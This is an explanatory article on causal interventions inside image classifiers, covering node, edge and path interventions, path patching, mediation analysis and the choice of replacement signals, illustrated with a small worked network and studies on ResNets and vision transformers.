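# Path interventions in the hidden layers of pretrained image classifiers

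## What it means to intervene inside an image classifier

A path intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter alters the signal along chosen connections, leaves the rest of the network as it was, and measures how much the prediction changes. In image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such experiments show which internal information a prediction depends on. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to computer vision under this name.

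### The parts of a classifier

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. The layers between the image and the final answer are the hidden layers. For the plainest kind of network, Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes one layer as

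aₗ = σ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Here aₗ₋₁ lists the activations of the previous layer, and Wₗ holds the weights, one number for each connection between a unit in the previous layer and a unit in this one. bₗ adds a constant to each unit, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants using labelled examples. In a pretrained network, training is finished, and these numbers stay fixed unless an experimenter changes them.

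Many image networks use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and applies the same weights at every position. This produces a map, called a channel, that shows where one pattern occurs and how strongly. The channels of one layer are the input to the next. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places this result near the start of modern attempts to look inside deep networks.

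The sizes of the layers determine how many places there are to intervene. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, which many intervention studies use. The 50-layer version takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions, and its last stage produces 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. The network averages each of those 2,048 channels over its positions, then computes a weighted sum of these averages, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

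ResNets also contain residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Instead of replacing its input x, a block of layers adds something to it:

y = F(x) + x

Kaiming He and colleagues added skip connections because networks without them got worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network without skip connections had an error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Adding skip connections to the 34-layer network reduced its error to 25.0%.

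Skip connections have a consequence for anyone who wants to cut something inside the network. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substituted the equation above into itself. For two blocks, with y₀ as the input, that gives

y₂ = y₀ + F₁(y₀) + F₂(y₀ + F₁(y₀))

In a residual network, the signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Veit and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks without retraining them. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 54-block residual network, deleting a single block made little difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the feature maps, where accuracy fell modestly. With ten blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, on a ten-class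 task where guessing would give 90%.

If cutting a route in a residual network doesn't change the output, the signal on that route may not have mattered, or enough of the computation may have survived on other routes. The routes are also not fully separate. F₂ receives the sum y₀ + F₁(y₀), and because F₂ is not linear, removing one term also changes what F₂ does with the other.

### What an attribution map leaves out

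The familiar way to explain a classifier's answer is an attribution map, a heat map that scores regions of the image by how much they contribute to the prediction. The simplest kind uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Other kinds cover part of the image and run the network again. For a photograph of a wolf, either method might produce a bright patch over the animal's head.

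Heat maps show which inputs matter but, as Barez and colleagues put it, not how the layers represent and use them. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a white wolf that a ResNet-18 labelled as a Malamute, a breed of sled dog. A heat map centred on the head would fit the correct label about as well as the wrong one. To find out why the network chose "Malamute", one has to know which channels responded to the head, which later channels they fed, and whether these pushed the wolf score up or down.

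It seems too strong to call attribution maps mere correlation, as critics often do, including Ahmad and colleagues, and Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*. Covering a patch of the image and rerunning the network is a real experiment, though only on the input. A gradient, too, gives the true effect of a very small change. The better objection is that a gradient gives only this effect, and the network can respond completely differently to a large change.

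*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that interpretability methods return convincing results for networks that have learned nothing. These methods include gradient-based saliency maps, which can still look plausible after researchers replace the trained weights with random ones.

### The network as a causal model

To trace evidence from the pixels through the hidden layers, researchers treat the network as a system of causes and effects. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which lists variables and gives an equation for computing each one from its direct causes. These equations are known in a neural network, unlike in medicine or economics, where most of the work is estimating them from data. The network's weights and constants specify how to compute each unit from the units that feed it, and the image is the only outside input.

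*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network in just this form, with X for the image, H₁ and H₂ for two hidden layers and Y for the scores:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

These equations are deterministic, so a given image and intervention always produce the same output. Running the network again with the intervention therefore gives an exact answer to any "what if" question about the network.

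The notation for such a question is the do-operator: do(Z = z′) means "set Z to z′, whatever its inputs are, and leave every other equation alone". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same step as swapping the function that computes Z for a constant. In practice the experimenter runs the image once and notes the logit of interest. On a second run of the same image, the experimenter overwrites the chosen activation as soon as the network has computed it and lets the later layers carry on from the altered value. The logit from the second run minus the logit from the first is the treatment effect. (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, subtract in the opposite order and call the result the indirect effect, so signs need care when one compares papers.)

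Researchers can run a classifier on the same image with and without an intervention, so they don't need a control group to measure the effect on that image. Medicine needs control groups because a doctor can never observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. Researchers studying a classifier need statistics only when they make a claim about a whole class of images.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They took a vision transformer, an image network built around attention layers instead of convolutions, and trained it further to recognise sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They then ran a recording of rain through it, but replaced the output of one module in the first block with the output that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753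 and the prediction flipped. Making the same swap in only the second or only the third block also flipped the prediction. Because the example uses one pair of recordings, it illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence about sound recognition in general.

An intervention can either fix a value or alter one of the equations, for instance by halving a weight. Ahmad and colleagues do something closer to the second. They compare the weights between two layers to switches that control how much signal gets through.

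The effect of an intervention can be measured exactly and still be hard to interpret. Bleher points out that setting an activation to zero can put the hidden layers in a state that no image would ever produce. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any from training, and part of the measured effect may come from this mismatch rather than from the missing information. Large networks also often contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this redundancy lets causal methods support several incompatible explanations of one behaviour, and notes that causal analyses, as well as saliency maps, have produced explanations of random networks.

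### Activity and effect

Researchers intervene on units, rather than only observing which ones respond, because a unit can respond reliably to a class without influencing the score for that class. Suppose that most of the wolves in a training set stand on snow, and that one hidden channel responds to snow. That channel may be strongly active on every wolf image an analyst tries, so ranking channels by how well they track the class would put it near the top. If the analyst then sets the channel to zero, runs the images again and finds that the wolf logit hasn't changed, the channel has no effect on the wolf score despite its correlation with the class.

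If silencing the snow channel doesn't change the wolf score, later layers may use snow only for other classes, such as ski slopes. Alternatively, the channel may affect the wolf score through two routes, one of which raises it by as much as the other lowers it. In that case, intervening on a single route would reveal effects that cancel out when the whole channel is silenced.

Several studies have scored units in trained networks by class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others, and then removed units to measure the effect on accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing channels at random. But overall accuracy can hide the importance of a channel that serves one class in a thousand, because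 losing that class barely changes the total. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) cites a fairer comparison, based on the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. By that measure, selectivity correlated with importance, but only weakly, at about 0.22 in absolute value. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant, and an analyst could not have distinguished them by their activity alone.

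It is just as hard to tell from a unit's activity whether the unit raises or lowers the class score. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strongly active unit can lower the score, even though activations are never negative after a ReLU. The team estimated how much each ResNet-50 channel contributed to the top logit on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. At every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. These estimates come from gradients, so the removal test that followed is stronger evidence. Removing the 2% of channels that the analysis identified for the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely intact. Across classes, choosing channels by contribution had this effect with fewer removals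 than choosing them by activation.

### Early interventions on image classifiers

In 2018, Narendra and colleagues asked whether a network's prediction would still be correct if a given filter were blacked out. They answered with fitted regressions rather than the network's own equations, reducing each filter's map to a single number and predicting it from the numbers for the filters one layer earlier. The fitted model was meant to stand in for the network, but how well it matched the network's accuracy varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it scored 90% where VGG-19 scored 91%, but only 73% where ResNet-32 scored 92%. For the small network LeNet-5, it scored 83% against the network's own 71%, which is also a failure because a stand-in should reproduce the network's mistakes. One plausible cause of the ResNet gap is that the fitted model connects only neighbouring layers,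 so it cannot represent ResNet's skip connections.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) observed in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that a network's structure and weights already form a causal model. They considered that model correct but of little use to people, because hardly anyone learns anything from hearing that a particular neuron caused a detection. They therefore wanted to intervene on something a person could recognise.

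Three or four autoencoders were trained for each classifier, at evenly spaced depths. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. These compressed a layer's activations into a set of feature maps, and their training favoured sparse, smooth maps and heavily penalised any change in the classifier's final output. Another reason for using autoencoders was that changing the compressed code should produce a more natural pattern of activations than changing the raw activations directly.

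Harradon and colleagues then ran images through the network, set each coded map to zero with a probability of 0.1, and recorded the effects on later layers. They fitted a Bayesian network (a model of how each variable's probabilities depend on the variables before it) to these records and used it to compute each feature's average effect on the output.

For a VGG-16 trained to detect pedestrians, the most influential feature had an expected effect of 0.175. A feature that traced a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that picked out feet had an effect of 0.0007. The network carried information about feet, but its output hardly depended on that information. The figure for feet is an average over the dataset, so feet could still matter in a few pictures, and it comes from a fitted model that recorded each feature only as high or low.

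After 2018 this work shifted mainly to language models. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising it in 2020 by applying causal mediation analysis (the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables) to neurons and attention heads. Path patching, which replaces the signal along selected connections only, was also developed on language models. Ahmad and colleagues brought interventions on connections back to image classifiers by scaling the weights that lead out of a unit and testing whether the class score changes. Unlike Harradon and colleagues, they do not try to find features that a person could name.

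## Choosing between a node, an edge and a path

Silencing a hidden unit removes its signal from every later unit that receives it, so opposing effects, like those suggested for the snow channel, can cancel out. The experimenter can instead change the signal to only one receiver, or along one chain of connections from the unit to the output. These three experiments often give different numbers for the same image.

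### A small network with two routes

A network with one input, three hidden units and one output is enough to show the difference:

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(2A − 1), C = ReLU(A), y = B − C

The output y is the score of one class, such as "wolf". A might be a channel that responds to pointed ears, B a later channel that raises the wolf score, and C a later channel that lowers it because sled dogs also have pointed ears.

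The clean input, x = 2, stands for the image under study. It gives A = 2, B = 3, C = 2 and y = 1. The reference input, x = 0, stands for an image without the evidence, and it sets all three units and the output to 0. Each experiment below runs the network on the clean input but gives some of A's receivers the value A takes on the reference input. Real experiments use zeros, averages or values from other images as replacements.

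| Units that receive the reference value of A | B | C | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| C only | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2 |

Unit A adds 3 to the class score through B and subtracts 2 through C. An analyst who replaced A everywhere would see only a net increase of 1 and might well rank A as a minor unit.

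### Three kinds of intervention

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, define node, edge and path interventions for any system of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. A node intervention forces a variable to a value for everything that depends on it, which is what the do-operator expresses. An edge intervention forces the value along only one outgoing arrow. (An edge here is a connection between variables, not a contour in an image.) One variable can therefore hold conflicting values on different arrows. For example, if A has arrows to B and C, B can receive 0 from A while C receives 2. A path intervention sets the variable at the start of a chain of arrows, but only for its effect along that chain.

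A node intervention is a special case of an edge intervention, in which all of the node's outgoing edges get the same value. An edge intervention is likewise a special case of a path intervention, in which every path beginning with that edge gets the same value.

In the small network, changing the edge from A to B has the same effect as changing the path through it, because B has only one route to the output. The two differ one step earlier, at the edge from x to A. If the experimenter sets x to 0 on that edge, A becomes 0 for both B and C, and y falls by 1. If the experimenter sets x to 0 only along the path x → A → B → y, C still receives the clean value of A, and y falls by 3.

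Path interventions are well defined only with the extra rule that no path in the set may be the beginning of another. For example, setting x = 0 along x → A and x = 2 along x → A → B would give x two different values for the signal that reaches B.

Finer interventions are also more numerous. Three successive convolutional layers with 64 channels each contain 192 nodes, 8,192 edges between neighbouring layers, and 262,144 paths from the first layer to the third. Testing the nodes first and examining edges only for the nodes that matter saves a lot of computation, but it can discard units like A, whose edges have large effects that nearly cancel.

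### Direct and indirect effects

Medical researchers have asked for decades how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and edge interventions formalise this question. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives the example of HIV drugs. A drug acts chemically on the patient, but its success also depends on whether patients keep taking it, and some drugs are harder to keep taking than others. A disappointing result could therefore come from the drug's chemical action or from patients not taking it consistently.

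Let T be 1 for a new drug and 0 for an old one, M the patient's adherence, and Y the outcome. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for a patient who receives the new drug but takes it only as reliably as they would have taken the old one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects use this quantity, with E for the average over patients:

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

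indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The two add up to the total effect of switching drugs. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace the definitions, which Pearl later adopted and renamed, to 1992 work by Robins and Greenland. In Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's terms, Y(1, M(0)) is the response to an edge intervention that sets T to 1 on the arrow to the outcome and to 0 on the arrow to adherence.

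The same definitions apply to the small network, with A as the treatment and B as the mediator. Changing A from 2 to 0 has an indirect effect of −3 on y, through B, and a direct effect of +2, through C. The effect through C counts as direct because it doesn't pass through the chosen mediator, even though no connection runs straight from A to y.

*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* divides the total differently. It measures the direct effect with adherence held at the level it would have under the new drug, whereas the formula above holds it at the level under the old one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) sets out both divisions. They give the same result when the effects of the two routes add, as in y = B − C, but can differ when the routes interact.

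In a deeper network, B − C would usually pass through another ReLU. With y = ReLU(B − C), the clean output is still 1. Replacing A for B alone lowers y by 1, and replacing it for C alone raises y by 2. These effects add up to +1, but replacing A for both units lowers y by 1. If the experimenter replaces A for C first and then for B, the second step lowers y from 3 to 0. The effect of the edge from A to B is therefore −1 or −3, depending on whether C receives the clean or the replacement value of A. Since image classifiers contain many non-linear steps, edge effects measured one at a time may not add up to the node effect.

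### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects extend this idea to any chosen set of routes from a treatment to an outcome. A difficulty arises when a chosen route shares an intermediate variable with a route outside the set.

To isolate the part of x's effect on y that passes through B, we have to give A its reference value, 0, when it feeds B and its clean value, 2, when it feeds C. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a variable a recanting witness in 2005. Steen and Vansteelandt explain the term by comparing the variable to a witness who gives one statement for one route and then retracts it in favour of another. Formally, a recanting witness is a variable that the treatment affects directly and from which at least one path in the chosen set and at least one path outside it continue to the outcome.

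The running example is a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. A workshop might raise people's confidence, which might both help them find work and relieve depression by other means. To measure how much of the workshop's benefit comes through finding work, researchers would need to know each person's confidence without the workshop, to determine whether they found a job, and with it, to determine the rest of the effect on depression. But each person was either invited or not, so the trial shows only one of these values.

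A larger trial wouldn't help, as a variant of the small network shows. Imagine that the equations describe people, A varies from person to person, and y = ReLU(B − C). In a very large trial, A is 0 for half of the people given x = 0 and 2 for the other half. Among people given x = 2, A is 1 for half and 3 for the other half. The trial can't show what value of A each person would have had under the other value of x.

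- If people with 0 would have had 1, and people with 2 would have had 3, then giving B the value of A at x = 0 and C the value at x = 2 produces an average y of 0.
- If people with 0 would have had 3, and people with 2 would have had 1, the same intervention produces an average y of 1.

Both populations would generate identical trial data, so the data can't determine the effect, and statisticians call the effect "not identified". Stronger assumptions can sometimes make it identifiable. For example, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that every path intervention is identified if all the relationships are linear and the random influences on the variables are independent and normally distributed.

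They prove that, without linearity, independence of the random influences is enough to identify any edge intervention. It is enough to identify a path intervention only if that intervention can be rewritten as an edge intervention on the treatment's own outgoing edges, which a recanting witness makes impossible. Experiments can't in general test the independence assumption, because it concerns what the same person would do under two conflicting treatments.

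This problem doesn't arise in a trained network because an experimenter can run it twice. The run on the reference input gives A = 0, the run on the clean input gives A = 2, and a third computation sends the first value to B and the second to C. The same fixed equations produced both values, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess how to pair them. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as units whose conflicting responses one might be able to construct.

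An intervention can produce an unnatural hidden state even when we can compute its result. In the original small network, with y = B − C, y is at least −0.5 on every input, but the intervention on the edge from A to B gives y = −2. B can be 0 only if A is at most 0.5, and then C is also at most 0.5, so B = 0 never occurs together with C = 2. Bleher's warning about setting activations to zero applies here too, because the combination is unnatural even though A takes both values, 0 and 2, on real inputs.

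### Path patching

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues turn path-specific effects into a general procedure for neural networks. They credit the first version to Wang and colleagues (2022), who measured how one attention head in a language model influences the inputs of selected later heads. The 2023 version handles any set of paths from input to output.

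The procedure begins by writing the network's output with a separate copy of the input for each path. The small network has two paths, so it needs two copies:

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) − 1) − ReLU(ReLU(x₂))

If both copies hold the same input, G gives the ordinary output of the network. For N paths and a chosen set P of paths to leave intact, the patched output is

G(x₁, …, x_N), with xᵢ = x_clean if path i is in P, and xᵢ = x_ref otherwise

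Leaving only the path through C intact gives G(0, 2) = −2, and leaving only the path through B intact gives G(2, 0) = 3. These are the values in the table. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the clean input the "reference" and the other input the "counterfactual", so readers of their paper need to translate.)

The same step turns Veit and colleagues' formula for two residual blocks into

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₀ + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂ + F₁(x₃))

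The copy x₃ belongs to the path that goes through both blocks. Patching only x₃ changes what F₂ receives from F₁ but leaves F₁'s direct contribution to the output unchanged. Patching the whole edge from the input to F₁ would change both x₁ and x₃.

Nobody has to write out all these copies for a deep network. To isolate one path, the experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the clean input and the reference input, and store the activations.
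2. Recompute the second node on the path, giving it the reference value of the first node and clean values from all its other inputs.
3. Recompute the next node on the path, giving it the new value of the node just before it on the path and clean values from everything else.
4. Continue in this way to the output, and subtract the clean output from the result.

For the path x → A → B → y, the recomputed value of A is 0, so the recomputed value of B is also 0. C isn't on the path, so it keeps its stored value of 2 even though it takes input from A. The output is 0 − 2 = −2, a change of −3. Likewise, in a residual network with a path through blocks 3, 7 and 12, block 5 would keep its clean output, although in an ordinary run a change in block 3 would reach it. A path intervention differs from an edge intervention because it holds these other nodes at their clean values. *Causal Abstraction*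 (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) classifies path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, because the value inserted at one step can come from an earlier intervention.

When an experimenter patches several paths at once, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same reference input for all of them. Suppose three units compute the same function and a later unit averages them. A single reference image gives an average that the network would produce for that image, while three different reference images give a blend that may not match any image. Using one reference also lets the software compute repeated terms once and store them. However, two paths with opposite effects can then look unimportant as a pair, even if each matters on its own. The researchers accept this because such a pair contributes nothing on the inputs tested, but they note that the paths might not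 cancel on other inputs.

They use path patching mainly to test claims that "only these paths matter". The test leaves the named paths intact, patches all the others, and measures how far the output moves. They divide the average movement by the movement from patching every path, and subtract this ratio from 1 to get the proportion explained, which can be negative. In the small network, patching every path moves y by 1. Testing the claim that only the path through B matters moves y from 1 to 3, so the claim scores 1 − 2/1, or −100%. The claim that only the path through C matters scores −200%. So a claim that includes only one of two opposed paths can reproduce the output less well than one that includes neither.

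In their main experiment, on a small two-layer language model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an existing account of how the model continues a phrase it has seen earlier in a text. The paths in the simplest version of that account explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths suggested by further tests raised this to 73.5%. Although the experiment did not involve image classifiers, it shows that a plausible account of which paths matter can leave out most of the effect.

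### Where the weight intervention belongs

The method that Ahmad and colleagues call a path intervention is an edge intervention in this hierarchy. Their name isn't strictly wrong, because Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen count a single edge as a path with two nodes. The method simultaneously multiplies the weights from one node to selected nodes in the next layer by a factor β between 0 and 1, and leaves all other weights unchanged. Multiplying a weight by β has the same effect as sending β times the node's output along that edge, so β = 0 cuts the edge. If the selection included every node that receives the signal, the experiment would be a node intervention.

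Cutting the weight from A to B in the small network makes B = ReLU(−1) = 0, and y changes by −3. Halving the weight makes B = 1, and y changes by −2. Halving the weight therefore has two-thirds of the effect of cutting it, because B does not respond in proportion to A.

The choice of target nodes strongly affects the result. Ahmad and colleagues work backwards from the output for one class and keep as targets the nodes whose removal significantly lowers that class's score. In the small network, cutting the edge from B to y lowers y by 3, and cutting the edge from C to y raises it by 2. Leaving aside the significance test, which needs many images, the method would keep B as a target and set C aside as a distraction. Node, edge and path interventions all give the same result at this last step because each hidden unit has only one connection to the class score.

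Edge and node interventions give different results one layer down. The method cuts only the edge from A to B and gives A an effect of −3, although removing A would lower y by just 1. The score therefore measures how much A supports the class through the nodes that the method has already selected. Measuring how much y would fall without A requires a node intervention.

At the layer below that, A is the only target. Cutting the edge from x to A changes the signal to both B and C, even though the method has already excluded C, and y falls by 1, whereas the path x → A → B → y has an effect of −3. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in later layers mediate the effects of interventions in earlier ones. A high score for a node in an early layer means that cutting its selected edges changes the class score, through any of the routes that follow. The graph of important nodes therefore doesn't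 show routes that each carry the measured effect from one end to the other, though it is easy to misread that way. To attribute the change to one chain of nodes, an experimenter would also have to keep every node off the chain at its clean value.

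## Choosing the images, the output measure and the replacement signal

After selecting the connections to test, an experimenter must choose which images to run, which number to read from the output, and what to send in place of the original signal. Each choice can change the measured effect, and some choices make it zero regardless of what the network computes.

### Images

An experiment on one image can help explain why a ResNet-18 labelled a white wolf as a Malamute, but it doesn't show how the network usually recognises wolves. To study that, the experimenter averages the treatment effect over many photographs of wolves. The average can hide opposing effects. For example, if a channel raises the wolf logit by 2 on snowy photographs and lowers it by 2 on forest photographs, its average effect is zero when the two settings are equally common. For a narrower question, such as how the network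 distinguishes wolves from Malamutes, the experimenter uses photographs of both classes.

Researchers often use only images that the network classifies correctly. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 such images per class to search for important connections in vision transformers. This filter makes sense for finding what supports a correct answer, but the findings then describe only the network's successes. Accuracy on these images also starts at 100% and can only fall, so the experimenter needs to compare the drop with the drop from a random intervention of the same size. It is better to study mistakes as a separate group, for example wolves that the network classifies as Malamutes, with the Malamute logit as the output measure.

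A finding also needs to be tested on images that weren't used to produce it. Suppose none of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last stage affects the wolf logit on average, but each channel's effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. If this variation is independent and roughly normal, the averages over 16 images have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the largest of the 2,048 averages will be around 0.85. That channel's average on 16 new images will probably be close to zero, because it was picked for having the largest average, even though every effect was measured exactly.

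Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five language models for the connections behind a simple copying task, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. Rare and common words gave different sets of connections, but those found with one group of words also worked on the others. A core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. This suggests that if wolves on snow and wolves in forests gave different sets, an experimenter should test each set on the other photographs before concluding that the network recognises wolves in two ways.

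### Output measures

The logit of the class is the most direct measure, but softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose that cutting a channel for dog-like faces lowers the wolf logit from 12 to 9 and the Malamute logit from 10 to 7. Both logits fall by 3, so the ratio of the wolf probability to the Malamute probability stays the same.

A logit difference, here wolf minus Malamute, stays at 2, which shows that the channel does nothing to separate these classes. The result depends on the comparison class, though. A dog-like face does not raise the logits of most of the other 998 ImageNet classes, so the wolf logit minus the average of all other logits would fall by almost 3.

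Probability is easier to understand than a logit, but it barely responds when the classifier is already very confident. With only two classes, the probability of "wolf" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wolf logit − Malamute logit))

If the Malamute logit stays at 2, a wolf logit of 12 gives wolf a probability of 0.99995. An intervention that lowers the wolf logit to 7 halves the margin between the two logits, but the probability only falls to 0.993. Lowering the wolf logit by another 5 brings the probability down to 0.5. An experimenter who cuts two equally important connections one after the other could therefore conclude that only the second mattered. Averages of probability have the same problem, because images near a tie dominate them.

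Accuracy is coarser still, since it changes only when the top class changes, but it is useful in practice because it shows whether the network still classifies the image correctly. Żukowska and colleagues select connections with a logit-based measure and then test the result by accuracy, because they hold that the test should differ from the selection criterion.

To compare images or networks, researchers often divide the effect by the total amount there was to lose. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does this for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The experiment damages a picture, restores the clean activation of one module in the image encoder, and measures M, the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the incorrect ones:

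share recovered = (M_restored − M_damaged) / (M_clean − M_damaged)

A recovery of 0.5 is 5% of a gap of 10 but 50% of a gap of 1, so scores are noisy when the gap is small. That study averaged across 100 images for each of 15 kinds of damage, and the problem affected its scores for brightness changes, which only slightly reduced the models' performance.

### Kinds of replacement signal

The table lists the usual replacements for a hidden activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement total if it is independent of the image under study, and partial if it can still carry information about that image.

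| Replacement | What the later units receive | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Total |
| Scaling | The original activation times a factor β between 0 and 1 | Partial, unless β = 0 |
| Noise | The original activation plus random numbers | Partial |
| Mean | The average activation over a chosen set of images | Total |
| Resampling | The activation from another image, drawn at random | Total |
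| Counterfactual | The activation from a version of the same image without the evidence | Partial |
| Optimal constant | The fixed value that disturbs the network's output least, on average | Total |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. In deletion, the later layers lose necessary information. In spoofing, they receive false information, which makes them process the image as if it were a different one or causes the mismatch with training that Bleher described. An experimenter measuring how much a channel's information matters is interested only in deletion.

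All total replacements delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in the language model GPT-2-small on one task, in which the model has to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage from these three common methods. The proportions could be quite different in an image classifier.

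#### Zero and scaling

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, even though it seems a natural choice for switching one off. If a unit is almost never zero on real inputs, setting it to zero can itself act as a strong, unusual signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes. *The Hydra Effect* describes networks trained with some layers randomly switched off as an exception, because their training already included missing signals.

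Convolutional networks may be another exception. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average maps. One plausible reason is that a channel after a ReLU often outputs zero on real images that lack its pattern, whereas the outputs of attention heads have no lower limit at zero. The best replacement in one kind of network may therefore be a poor one in another, and the choice can change which parts an experimenter judges important.

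Scaling makes a smaller change, and halving a channel's activation often gives a value that the channel takes on some other image. But the weaker signal still carries information about the picture's content to the later layers, so a small effect at β = 0.5 doesn't show that the network could do without the signal.

#### The mean

The mean is arguably the most general guess at an unknown value, but an average of real activations may not resemble any of them.

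Suppose that two numbers in a hidden layer encode the direction an animal faces, as the cosine and sine of its angle. Every real image then gives a point on a circle of radius 1. If all directions are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle, (0, 0), which lies at a distance of 1 from every real activation and doesn't represent any direction.

A later unit could respond to this impossible state. Take

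U = ReLU(0.5 − |a| − |b|)

which a network can compute with ordinary units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). On the circle, |a| + |b| is always at least 1, so U is zero on every real image. At the centre, U is 0.5. If U feeds the class score, replacing a and b with their means measures an effect of a unit that plays no part in normal classification.

The choice of images used to compute the mean also matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes that mean and resampling replacements remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what those inputs have in common. This is easy to overlook when studying a single class. If an ear channel averages 4 on wolves and 0.2 across all of ImageNet, replacing it with the wolf average leaves most of the evidence for "wolf" in place, while replacing it with the ImageNet average removes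 that evidence. The optimal constant has the same weakness, since the value that changes the output least on a set of wolves may well be one that always signals "wolf".

#### A signal from another image

Resampling avoids the centre of the circle because each replacement comes from a real image, so replacing a and b together with values from any other image leaves U at zero. Resampling also averages the effects of many replacements, whereas replacing with the mean measures the effect of one averaged activation.

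This protection disappears if the experimenter replaces only one of the two numbers, because two real values can form an unreal combination, like B = 0 and C = 2 in the small network. If one image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), taking a from the second and b from the first gives (0, 0), the same impossible state as the mean. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual units will eventually produce unreal combinations for almost any shape the real activations can form. The exception is a box aligned with the units, where every combination of individually possible values occurs.

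Grant and colleagues consider an unreal activation harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, and harmful if it activates a pathway that real images don't, as with U. They also caution that changes to several inputs of a unit can cancel in its total, which matters for work with single connections because the signal on each connection is still wrong even though the unit's output stays the same.

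A replacement signal from another image also adds that image's content. In the sound-recognition example from Cirillo and colleagues, the replacement both removed evidence of rain and added evidence of a vacuum cleaner. When the question is about what one image contains, it is better to take the signal from a version of the same image that differs only in the evidence of interest.

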